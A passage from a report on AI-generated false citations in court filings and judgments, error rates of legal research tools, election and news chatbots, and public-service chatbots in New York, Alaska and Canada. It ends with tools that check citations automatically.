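Pfefferkorn found no US prosecutors in the data up to October 2025. By January 2026 the data included one, in *Kjoller v. California*, where Charlotin records a fabricated case, a misrepresented case and a misrepresented legal rule. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most criminal prosecutions in England, has had to admit twice in one year that it cited nonexistent cases.

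The first admission concerned two people whom Romania wanted to extradite. Each had received several short prison sentences, which the Romanian courts had combined into totals of four and five months. English law required a sentence of at least four months for extradition. Under *Pilecki*, a 2008 decision by what was then the UK's highest court, this minimum applied to the total. The appellants argued that *Pilecki* no longer applied. In June 2025 the CPS, acting for the Romanian authorities, filed a document that cited several later cases, two of which did not exist, as proof that courts still followed *Pilecki*.

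Sweeting (2026), in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, describes how the error survived for eight months:

1. A CPS lawyer prepared the document dated 3 June 2025.
2. Nine days later, a barrister working for the CPS repeated both citations in a second document.
3. In September another judge gave permission for the appeals without anyone noticing the error.
4. By 2 February 2026 the barrister had failed to find the cases and told the CPS. That day's written argument left them out but did not tell the court why.
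5. On 3 February the appellants' lawyers, who had also searched for the cases, raised the matter with the CPS.

The CPS acknowledged the error and apologised within days. In a letter in March, it told the court that the citations probably came from AI, but said the main failure was that the lawyer had not checked the document. Senior managers reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and found no similar problems. The March letter wrongly stated that the appellants had found the error first. The CPS corrected this in June and apologised again.

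Mr Justice Sweeting accepted the apology and the assurance that nobody had meant to mislead the court. He found that the false cases had not affected the judgment, because they had been discovered before the hearing. He also agreed with the CPS about *Pilecki*, so the two invented cases had been cited for a correct statement of the law.

A year earlier, the High Court had warned in *Ayinde*, another case about invented citations, that lawyers who failed to check their research could face prosecution (AP's *UK judge warns of risk to justice*). Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* notes that Sweeting's ruling does not indicate that he used the *Ayinde* guidance to decide whether to take further action.

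The second admission came in October 2026, in a challenge by a boy whom the CPS was prosecuting for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. A senior crown prosecutor's written reasons for continuing the prosecution referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, that does not exist. She cited it in the record of her own decision, although *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) presents it as a citation to the court. The error is arguably more serious in that record than in a submission to the court, because she was using the case to help decide whether a child should stand trial.

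In a witness statement of 15 October she called the citation an error and said she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision of 2009. She may have confused the two names, which are similar, and *R v JTB* does concern the criminal responsibility of children. But the date she gave was 15 years out, and the boy's lawyers argued that *R v JTB* does not contain the principles she had drawn from *R v J*, which would mean that she got more than the name wrong.

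The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference, because the question was whether the principles in her record were wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges had already rejected her criticisms of the others. They dismissed the challenge. According to Rose, the court did not establish how the citation had got into the record or indicate that it would take any action. AI is a possible cause, but there is no admission like the one in the extradition case, and a single wrong name and date is weak evidence of AI use.

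Both cases illustrate why an invented authority may do less damage in court than an invented study does in a report. Judges can look up the law themselves and accept a correct principle even if the case cited for it does not exist, whereas a reader can't confirm a claim about asthma prescriptions in the same way. But this protection works only if a judge examines the reasoning, and few decisions to prosecute reach the High Court.

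### Orders withdrawn by two US judges

A false statement in a judge's order is worse than one in a lawyer's brief, because the parties must obey the order until somebody changes it. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued orders with serious errors in unrelated cases. Both judges withdrew their orders after the parties pointed out the errors (ABA Journal, *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*).

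According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Wingate's order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to the case. Neals's order attributed invented quotations to the defendants. Looking up case names would not have revealed these errors. Finding them required comparing the orders with the papers in each case, and the parties were best placed to do that because they had written most of those papers.

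The public learned the cause when Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, published both judges' replies to his letters on 23 October. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft his order. Neals attributed the errors in his order to a law school intern's use of AI. His letter is better evidence than FedScoop's report that law clerks were responsible in both cases. These admissions are strong evidence of AI use, although the judges did not publish the prompts or the output.

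Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that both judges wrote that the orders had skipped their chambers' usual review. Neals called the release of his draft "human error", which reasonably describes how the order became public but not how the false quotations got into it. That description also assumes that the usual review would have caught such errors. This seems likely for Wingate's order, since anyone who knew the case would have noticed the wrong parties, but it is less certain for a plausible quotation in a long securities case. Both judges said they had since improved how they review rulings.

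In these two cases the judges' own staff introduced the errors. An invented case can also reach an order through a party's lawyer, because US judges often ask the winning side to draft the order and then sign it. In a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, the trial judge ruled against the wife in an order that relied partly on two nonexistent cases and was apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer. The wife appealed, and the state's Court of Appeals set the order aside in June 2025.

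Vaquill notes that some US entries in Charlotin's database now list a judge, in at least one case together with a lawyer. The number of judges recorded is small, since only about 20 US entries are for anyone other than lawyers and self-represented litigants. The count is probably incomplete, because judges rarely investigate one another's drafts and can correct an order without explaining what went wrong.

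### False citations printed in real judgments

When judges condemn an invented case, they usually print its name and often its full citation. Sweeting's judgment names both of the CPS's invented extradition cases, with the year, court and case number, immediately followed by the sentence "Neither of these authorities exists". Castel's order in *Mata* also named the cases that ChatGPT had invented and described their contents.

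A judgment that names an invented case, even to warn that it is false, puts the false citation in a genuine official document. Legal databases use software to recognise citations, and a correctly formatted citation looks the same whether or not the case exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the databases represent such authorities. A lawyer who searches for the invented case may find a real judgment that mentions it. Anyone who reads the whole paragraph will learn that the case is false, but an excerpt that ends with the citation would omit the warning.

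As with KPMG's study, a chatbot could repeat the false citation after finding that excerpt in a search or training on the judgment and the news stories about it. How often this happens is unknown. A model might equally learn that the case is widely known to be false.

The number of false citations printed in court decisions is growing. Most of the mid-January 2026 entries in Charlotin's database record between one and six fabricated cases each. If the database's 2,184 decisions printed an average of two each, they would contain more than 4,000 false citations.

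Judges have good reasons to print invented citations in their orders. The parties need to know exactly which citations the court rejected, and an appeal court needs to be able to check the finding. A lawyer who gets the same false case from a chatbot can search for it and find the warning. Leaving out the case number would make the citation harder to copy but also harder to find. A simpler solution is to put the word "nonexistent" inside the citation, so that any excerpt containing the citation also contains the warning.

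### Error rates of legal research tools

The big legal publishers sell AI tools that search the publishers' own collections of judgments and legislation and link each answer to its sources. This should prevent most invented cases. In their advertising, Casetext claimed the method eliminated hallucinations, Thomson Reuters claimed it avoided them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

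Magesh, Surani and their colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from changing the measure after seeing the results. They asked each tool more than 200 legal questions and graded the answers by hand. Some of the questions were ordinary research queries, while others concerned recent changes in the law, differences between jurisdictions, or simple facts about a case. Another group contained a false assumption, to see whether the tool would correct it.

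An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and answers without adequate sources counted as incomplete. By this measure, the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. All did better than GPT-4 without retrieval.

The error rate depends on whether incomplete answers are counted. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on about 17% of questions, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. If incomplete answers are excluded, about 20% of Lexis+ AI's answers were wrong, compared with more than 40% of Ask Practical Law AI's. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 33% of questions and answered 42% accurately, so 44% of its complete answers were wrong.

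These figures count other errors as well as invented cases. Many of the errors involved real judgments that the tool misinterpreted, for example by treating one side's argument as the court's decision or by relying on a case that a later court had overruled.

Both companies objected. Thomson Reuters complained that the first version of the study had used case law questions to test Ask Practical Law AI, a product meant for practical guidance. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to its Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated more often. The company also said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers typically ask. This could be consistent with the Stanford result, since the researchers included questions designed to be difficult, but outsiders can't check an internal test. LexisNexis argued that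 its "hallucination-free" promise covered only linked citations, which lead to real documents, though many lawyers would understand the promise much more broadly.

The study's figures are now more than two years old, and the companies have since changed their products and the models behind them. Lawyers still cite the figures as current. UNC Law Library wrote in June 2026 that such systems hallucinate "at rates of 17%-33%", citing the version published in a journal in 2025. HalluHard, the more recent test by Fan and colleagues, also covers legal cases, but it used general models rather than legal products and mostly counted individual claims, so it can't show whether legal tools have improved.

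Court decisions confirm that specialised legal tools still produce errors. Of the 117 US entries involving lawyers that name a tool, Vaquill counts about 57 that name ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 that name products sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". A law firm that banned ChatGPT but trusted every citation from its legal database would still be at risk.

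## Chatbots asked about news, voting and public services

When a voter asks a chatbot about a registration deadline, nobody checks the answer before the voter reads it, whereas someone could have checked the reports, filings and orders in the earlier cases before they reached the public. The chatbot also writes a new answer for each user, so there is no single document to correct afterwards. Many of these products search the web before answering, so error rates from tests of models answering from memory don't apply to them.

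### Seven chatbots before the 2026 midterms

Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google Search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The firm running the test, Dewey Digital, had analysed 151,872 answers by late October, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* by the nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026).

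The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Some were about the policies, backgrounds, controversies and chances of winning of candidates in 63 close races for Congress and state governor, and others were about voting rules. These questions are more realistic than ones a researcher makes up, although people may phrase a question to a chatbot differently from a search.

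Gardner gives four error rates, which differ in the questions they cover and in how serious an error has to be.

| Questions | What the figure counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Voting logistics, October sample | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Voting logistics, October sample | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| All questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
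| All questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |

An answer could mislead a voter if it might cause them to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step. The 13.9% includes both invented answers and outdated ones, such as a deadline correctly copied from a page about the 2024 election. Combining them makes sense for assessing the risk to voters, because either could cause someone to miss the real deadline, but the figure doesn't measure how often the models made something up.

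Individual products varied widely around this average. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of these questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors.

Gardner does not say who or what graded the answers, or whether the researchers used the public chatbots or the companies' interfaces for software developers. Organisers of a 2024 election test noted in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces "don't always provide the same answers" as the public websites. A company may add search, special instructions or links to official sites only in its public product. A reliable ranking would therefore require putting the same questions to the versions that voters use. The nonprofit promised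 a full methodology with its final report in November.

In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers asked four of the questions in both English and Spanish. In Spanish, 32% of the voting answers were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. Declining to answer is safer than giving a wrong date, but these voters would have had to look elsewhere, and often to read the rules in English.

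### Why other election tests gave different rates

Error rates in several other tests ranged from zero to just over half. In January 2024 about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces and rated 51% of the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*. Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

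States United's *AI and Elections* reports that the factual error rates of ChatGPT and Google AI fell to zero, from 6.9% and 8.2% in an earlier round, but their answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. An answer with no false statements can still keep someone from voting, for example if it gives the right polling hours but omits the identification a voter must bring. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that counted omissions and found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated.

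For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county. Listing the right races requires knowing which districts an address is in, and the chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time. ChatGPT included a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

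| Test | Products | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert test, January 2024 | 5 models | Answers that experts rated inaccurate | 51% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | 4 chatbots | Election answers with a factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | 7 products | Voting-logistics answers that were wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Washington Post, October 2026 | 6 chatbots | Failures to name the congressional district | 48% |
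| States United, 2026 | 2 products | Factual errors | 0% |

These figures don't show a trend, because each test used its own questions, products and definition of an error. The figure of zero is the best evidence that some chatbots have improved, since it comes from a repeated test, but it covers only two products and common questions. Results are likely to be worse for a voter who asks for the complete ballot for a particular address.

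Many of the errors in the Post's test came from websites that had wrong information and seemed to be partly written by AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to supply their chatbots with trusted election data, but this did not prevent significant errors. Chatbots could similarly pick up the false claims in KPMG's study and repeat them.

It is unclear how many voters rely on these answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) reports that roughly a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily, but that only a small proportion of voters knowingly use them for political information. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. That figure may include people who read the AI summary above ordinary search results.

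### Answers about the news

The largest study of chatbots' answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries collected answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, all based on real audience questions, and could add its own.

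Journalists at each broadcaster then judged the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (opinions or value judgements the assistant added to a broadcaster's reporting). For each criterion, they recorded no problem, some problem or a significant problem. EBU (2025) reports more than 3,000 evaluated answers but bases its main percentages on the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

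At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of answers, and 81% had some problem. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers, accuracy problems in 20% and context problems in 14%. These shares overlap because one answer can fail on several criteria.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
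| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini accounts for many of the problems. Without it, about 34% of answers have a significant problem, and about 18% have a significant sourcing problem.

The 20% figure for accuracy is closer to the share of false answers than the 45% figure, which is often quoted as that share. The 20% also includes misquotation, however. An answer could fail on sourcing because it cited no source, even if every statement in it was true. Other answers failed on sourcing because their citations did not support their claims, a problem that also persists in research answers written with search.

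When Radio France asked Gemini "Did Elon Musk do a Nazi salute?", the chatbot presented a joke from a satirical radio programme as evidence, misquoted it and credited it to Radio France. The accompanying link worked, but it led to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information.

The assistants did worst on stories that were changing quickly or full of detail. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), including the broadcasters' own questions, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study.

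Two features of the study may have raised the error rates. The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their material where possible. Ordinary users seldom do this, and it may have led assistants to credit broadcasters with things they had not published. The judges also worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, and the EBU is campaigning for more control over that use. Misquotations and links to the wrong newspaper are still errors despite these features.

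In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second. The second study used free versions of all four assistants, but the first may not have, so the change is only a rough measure of progress.

No full repeat of the study seems to have followed in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers the EBU's call for stricter rules in July, still gives the 2025 figures. Developers had by then replaced the models tested, so 45% is not an estimate for current chatbots. More people now use chatbots for news. The same article cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents did so, up from the 7% that the EBU and BBC had cited a year earlier.

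The Columbia Journalism Review published a narrower test in March 2025. Its researchers gave eight AI search tools passages from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. The test is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that tools with web access could fail to identify the source of a passage.

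### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to tell business owners about the city's rules, so any errors would appear under the city's name rather than a technology company's, as they do with a general chatbot. THE CITY (2024) quotes a press release promising "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

In 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY found that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. Wilkins recounts in *Fight City Hall* that it said a shop could refuse cash, although the city had banned cashless stores in 2020. VICE reported that it also gave landlords advice that amounted to discriminating against tenants with federal housing vouchers.

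Wilkins reports that the chatbot presented relevant information about tips but drew the wrong conclusion from it, telling employers they could keep some of their workers' tips. Retrieval may therefore have worked even though the answer was wrong. A link to the city's page would have looked reassuring to an employer who didn't open it.

The chatbot almost certainly used a language model. VICE reports that it ran on Microsoft's Azure AI, a service that offers such models, and a scripted chatbot would be unlikely to draw an unlawful conclusion from correct information. Neither news organisation names the model in its account.

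The city kept the chatbot online and added a warning that users should double-check every answer, through the links it provided or on the city's business website, and should not treat its answers as legal or professional advice. A shopkeeper who followed this warning would still have had to read the city's pages, so the chatbot would have saved them little more than the search. In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to government services in general, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*.

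Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, decided to close the chatbot. He cited both its quality and its cost, which he put at around half a million dollars. The Markup (2026) reports that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000. At the end of January, the city had no date for taking it down. VICE writes that Mamdani "quickly killed" it but gives no date.

### The Alaska courts' probate assistant

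Alaska's court system found false answers while it was still testing its chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), which it built with the legal technology company LawDroid. AVA explains probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. Many people go through probate without a lawyer, soon after a death in the family. AVA uses a language model, and Thomson Reuters says it combines retrieval with generative AI so that it bases its answers on the court's own material.

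The models behind AVA were instructed to use only the supplied documents, but the team had trouble stopping them from adding information from elsewhere. When testers asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, though the state has none. A team member told NBC News, in an article preserved by the AI Incident Database, that hallucinations occurred "regardless of the model".

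The court system's AVA chatbot project was planned for three months but took more than a year, according to Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed*. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said the team had wanted AVA to match what staff at the courts' self-help centre tell people, but had "shifted" its goals. The courts released AVA in January 2026, according to NACM's *Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026).

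According to Court Leader (2026), staff tested AVA with 91 questions, recording the answers and judging their accuracy and clarity. LawDroid then adjusted the system to bring its answers closer to the approved content. After several rounds, the team cut the list to 15 questions for continued checking.

Fifteen questions are enough to show whether an update has broken something important, but too few to establish a low error rate. A chatbot that gets 10% of questions wrong has about a 21% chance of answering all 15 correctly if they are chosen at random. With 91 questions, the chance is less than one in 10,000. The developers had also used the same questions to improve AVA, so it will probably do better on them than on the questions grieving relatives ask. New questions drawn from real conversations would give a fairer measure.

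### Canada's tax chatbot and telephone agents

Most tests of public chatbots don't include human answers for comparison. Canada's auditor general tested both chatbots and human agents in an audit of the Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors made 167 calls to the agency's telephone agents between February and May 2025 with general tax questions. They also put six questions to Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website, and to other AI tools publicly available online.

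| Who or what answered | Area | Accurate | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone agents | Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Telephone agents | Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Telephone agents | Business taxes | 54% | 31% |
| Charlie | Two questions from each area | 2 of 6 | Not given |
| Other public AI tools | The same six questions | 5 of 6 | Not given |

Nardi (2025), in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie'*, reported that the Canada Revenue Agency's C$18 million chatbot, Charlie, answered incorrectly 66% of the time. That figure is correct for the six questions tested, but six are too few to estimate an error rate. Charlie's true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The result for the other tools, which the auditors do not name, is nearly as uncertain.

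The figures for the agents are based on more evidence than Charlie's, and they are worse for individual taxes. They cover only general questions, which make up about a fifth of the calls agents answer. In recorded calls about a person's own account, the auditors judged 93% of answers on individual taxes accurate. The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings but, in its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), called 167 calls a small sample.

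Charlie probably did not use a language model when the auditors tested it. The agency announced it in February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, and the auditors describe it as giving brief automated help with frequently asked questions. The agency moved Charlie to generative AI only in November 2025, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). However, a generative test version existed by October, and the auditors do not specify which version they used. If they tested the old one, its four wrong answers should not be counted as hallucinations. The public tools that performed better are more likely to have been language models.

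The agency reports that the new version scored about 90% in tests before release, but says it cannot confirm the accuracy of real answers without reviewing every interaction. Reviewing every interaction is unnecessary, because grading a random sample of 400 answers would be enough to estimate an accuracy of 90% to within about three percentage points. The agency already reviews more than 130,000 telephone calls a year.

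Such a check would be worth the effort because so many people use Charlie. By late 2025 they had asked it more than 18 million questions, or roughly three million a year. At that rate, even 90% accuracy would mean about 300,000 wrong answers a year. Telephone agents make more errors on general questions, but their errors vary from agent to agent, while a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about the same rule.

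### Who answers for a chatbot's statement

Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered a chatbot's incorrect answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied in time and learned that the airline did not give the discount after travel.

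The chatbot's reply contradicted the correct policy on the page it linked to. This would count as an unsupported citation in this reference if a language model had written the reply. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, but the conversation took place more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was more likely an older system with scripted answers. The case therefore probably did not involve an AI hallucination, although lawyers often cite it in discussions of them.

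Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

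The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. Rivers found that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not, so Moffatt did not have to check the chatbot against the linked page. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

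None of these steps depends on how the chatbot produces its answers, so the reasoning should apply equally to a language model. However, Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision, and courts need not follow it.

The *Moffatt* ruling also fits some chatbots better than others. Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer. A voter who gets a wrong deadline from a free chatbot has a weaker relationship with its developer, and would struggle to put a dollar value on a lost vote. New York, Alaska and Canada's tax agency chose to answer the public through chatbots on their own websites, so they can hardly deny responsibility for the answers. But *Moffatt* does not address whether a government owes users compensation for a wrong answer.

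The case also does not settle how much legal protection a warning gives a chatbot's operator. Air Canada tried to rely on the terms of its tariff but did not give the tribunal a copy of them, so Rivers rejected that defence for lack of evidence. A New York shopkeeper who stopped taking cash on the chatbot's advice would have had to explain why they ignored an instruction on the same page to double-check that advice.

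## What checks catch before publication

Unlike a chatbot's answer, a report or court filing is usually handled by several people before it reaches its readers. Any of them can check that a cited source exists, that its details are right and that it supports the claim. Software can now do much of this checking, but it also flags many genuine references, so people still have to review the results.

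### Three checks and what they miss

| Check | How to do it | Who or what can do it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Search for the title, or the case name and number | Anyone with a search engine; software | Many wrong details, unsupported citations, and false works that have entered a database |
| Are its details right? | Compare the author, title, year and link with the publisher's record | A careful assistant; software | Unsupported citations |
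| Does it support the claim? | Find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim | Someone who understands the subject; models, less reliably | Errors in the source itself |

Searching for a title takes about a minute, but a match doesn't prove that the source is real. After the judge in *Mata* attached one of ChatGPT's invented cases to his order, Westlaw and Lexis added its full text to their databases, according to UNC Law Library. Their software also linked citations in the text to other fake cases. The companies replaced the text with an image within a few days.

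False titles can also spread without AI. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited a real article, on a method called AugMix, under the same wrong title, and traced the mistake to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website for conference papers. Anyone who searched for the wrong title would have found many papers citing it, which would have made it seem correct.

Checking a citation's details exposes errors, but someone must then decide how serious they are. Many mismatches are harmless, because an article's title or year may change between the preprint and the journal version. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) recommends correcting wrong details in a citation to a real work, rejecting a citation to an invented one, and marking unclear cases as uncertain.

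Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested this check on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI tools for searching academic literature. The checking software matched 93 with high confidence, of which 14 had minor errors. It marked the other seven as suspicious, but Tay looked them up and found that all were real. Some had no DOI, so the software could match them only by title.

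Tools that retrieve papers for a language model can prevent it from inventing references as it writes. The software labels each paper it retrieves, the model cites those labels, and ordinary code rejects any draft with a label that isn't on the list. Tay points out that the model can still misdescribe a paper the software did retrieve.

To check whether a source supports a claim, someone has to read the source, which took the two postgraduates in the HalluHard study about five minutes per claim. At that speed, checking one claim for each of 500 references would take about 42 hours. Some tools also attempt this check. Tay mentions SemanticCite, which classifies citations as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain.

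*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) introduces a test of this ability on court decisions. Some of the test's false claims add a plausible detail that the decision does not contain, such as a length of sentence or a judge's name. A checker must therefore notice when a detail is missing from the source as well as when a claim contradicts it. Even a claim that passes all three checks can be false if the source is wrong, as KPMG's study was.

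### CiteAudit

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates the first two checks. One model extracts the references from a document. The software then looks for each one among references it has already verified and, if necessary, on the web. Another model compares the details, and if a reference is still doubtful, the software searches Google Scholar and publishers' pages. It labels a reference fake if it finds no matching work or if an important detail is wrong, so "fake" includes many corrupted references.

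The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* gives CiteAudit's accuracy as 97.2%, a figure from the first version of the CiteAudit paper. The current version uses a different model for the final judgement and reports 94.9% accuracy on references from real papers. The table compares CiteAudit with other checkers on the same references.

| Checker | False references caught, of 467 | Genuine references flagged, of 2,889 | Accuracy |
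|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 (75%) | 412 (14%) | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 (75%) | 756 (26%) | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78%) | 1,379 (48%) | 55.9% |
| GPTZero | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) | 55.7% |
| Approving every reference | 0 | 0 | 86.1% |

The last row shows the calculated result of approving every reference. Because most of the references were genuine, this would have been more accurate than using any checker in the table except CiteAudit. GPTZero, whose maker exposed the errors in KPMG's study, and GPT-5.2 each flagged nearly half of the genuine references as false.

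GPT-5.2 did far better on a second set of references, for which Shi and colleagues created false references by altering official bibliographic records. It flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 94% of the genuine references in the second set, but only 26% in the first. A publisher therefore can't assume that a checker will be as accurate on its own documents as it was on a test collection. Shi and colleagues also noticed that commercial models did not reliably search the web when told to, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

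CiteAudit's figures come from its developers, and an independent test would be more convincing. Its advantage over a general chatbot is still plausible, because it must search for a reference before rejecting it.

Xu and colleagues' results are another reason not to ask a chatbot whether a reference is real. They gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and the models judged an average of 38% correctly, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. The invalid references may have been unusually misleading, since they had already got past authors and reviewers.

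### What 97% accuracy means for 500 references

Suppose a report has 500 references, 25 of them false, and a checker correctly identifies 97% of both the genuine and the false ones. It will catch about 24 of the false references (0.97 × 25) and wrongly flag about 14 of the 475 genuine ones (0.03 × 475). A second checker might catch just as many false references but wrongly flag half of the genuine ones.

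| | 97% right on both kinds | Flags half of the genuine references |
|---|---|---|
| False references caught | 24 | 24 |
| Genuine references flagged | 14 | 238 |
| Total flagged | 38 | 262 |
| Share of flagged references that are false | 63% | 9% |
| Time to look up the flagged references, at one minute each | 38 minutes | 4 hours 22 minutes |

Looking up all 500 titles would take more than eight hours, so the more accurate checker saves a lot of work. The less accurate checker saves about half of that time, but someone would have to look up roughly ten genuine references for every false one. An editor who deleted every reference it flagged without checking them would remove half of the report's genuine sources.

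False alarms make up a larger share of the flags when errors are rarer, as with the software judge that scores summaries. If only five of the 500 references are false, the 97% checker will catch four or five of them but also flag about 15 genuine references, so only about one flag in four will be correct.

Xu and colleagues audited published papers with software that wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the references it checked. Even so, 71% of its 2,530 flags were false alarms. Of the flagged references, 1,301 were valid and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources.

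### Checking legal citations

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested models as checkers of legal citations. The three Princeton researchers built a dataset called LePhantomCite from 1,000 excerpts of US appeal briefs and 300 statements by language models about what a case decided. The briefs date from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI. The researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts:

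- a citation that leads to no case
- a case name that does not match the citation
- a wrong page number
- a quotation with one or two words changed
- a false account of what the court decided

Each model had to find the false parts of a text. The researchers ran some models as agents, which could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US judgments, for up to 30 steps before answering. They measured recall, the share of errors that a model found, and precision, the share of its flags that were correct. The table's last column is calculated from these two figures.

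| System | Recall | Precision | False alarms per 100 errors in the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% | About 100 |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | About 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 66.9% | 16.9% | About 329 |
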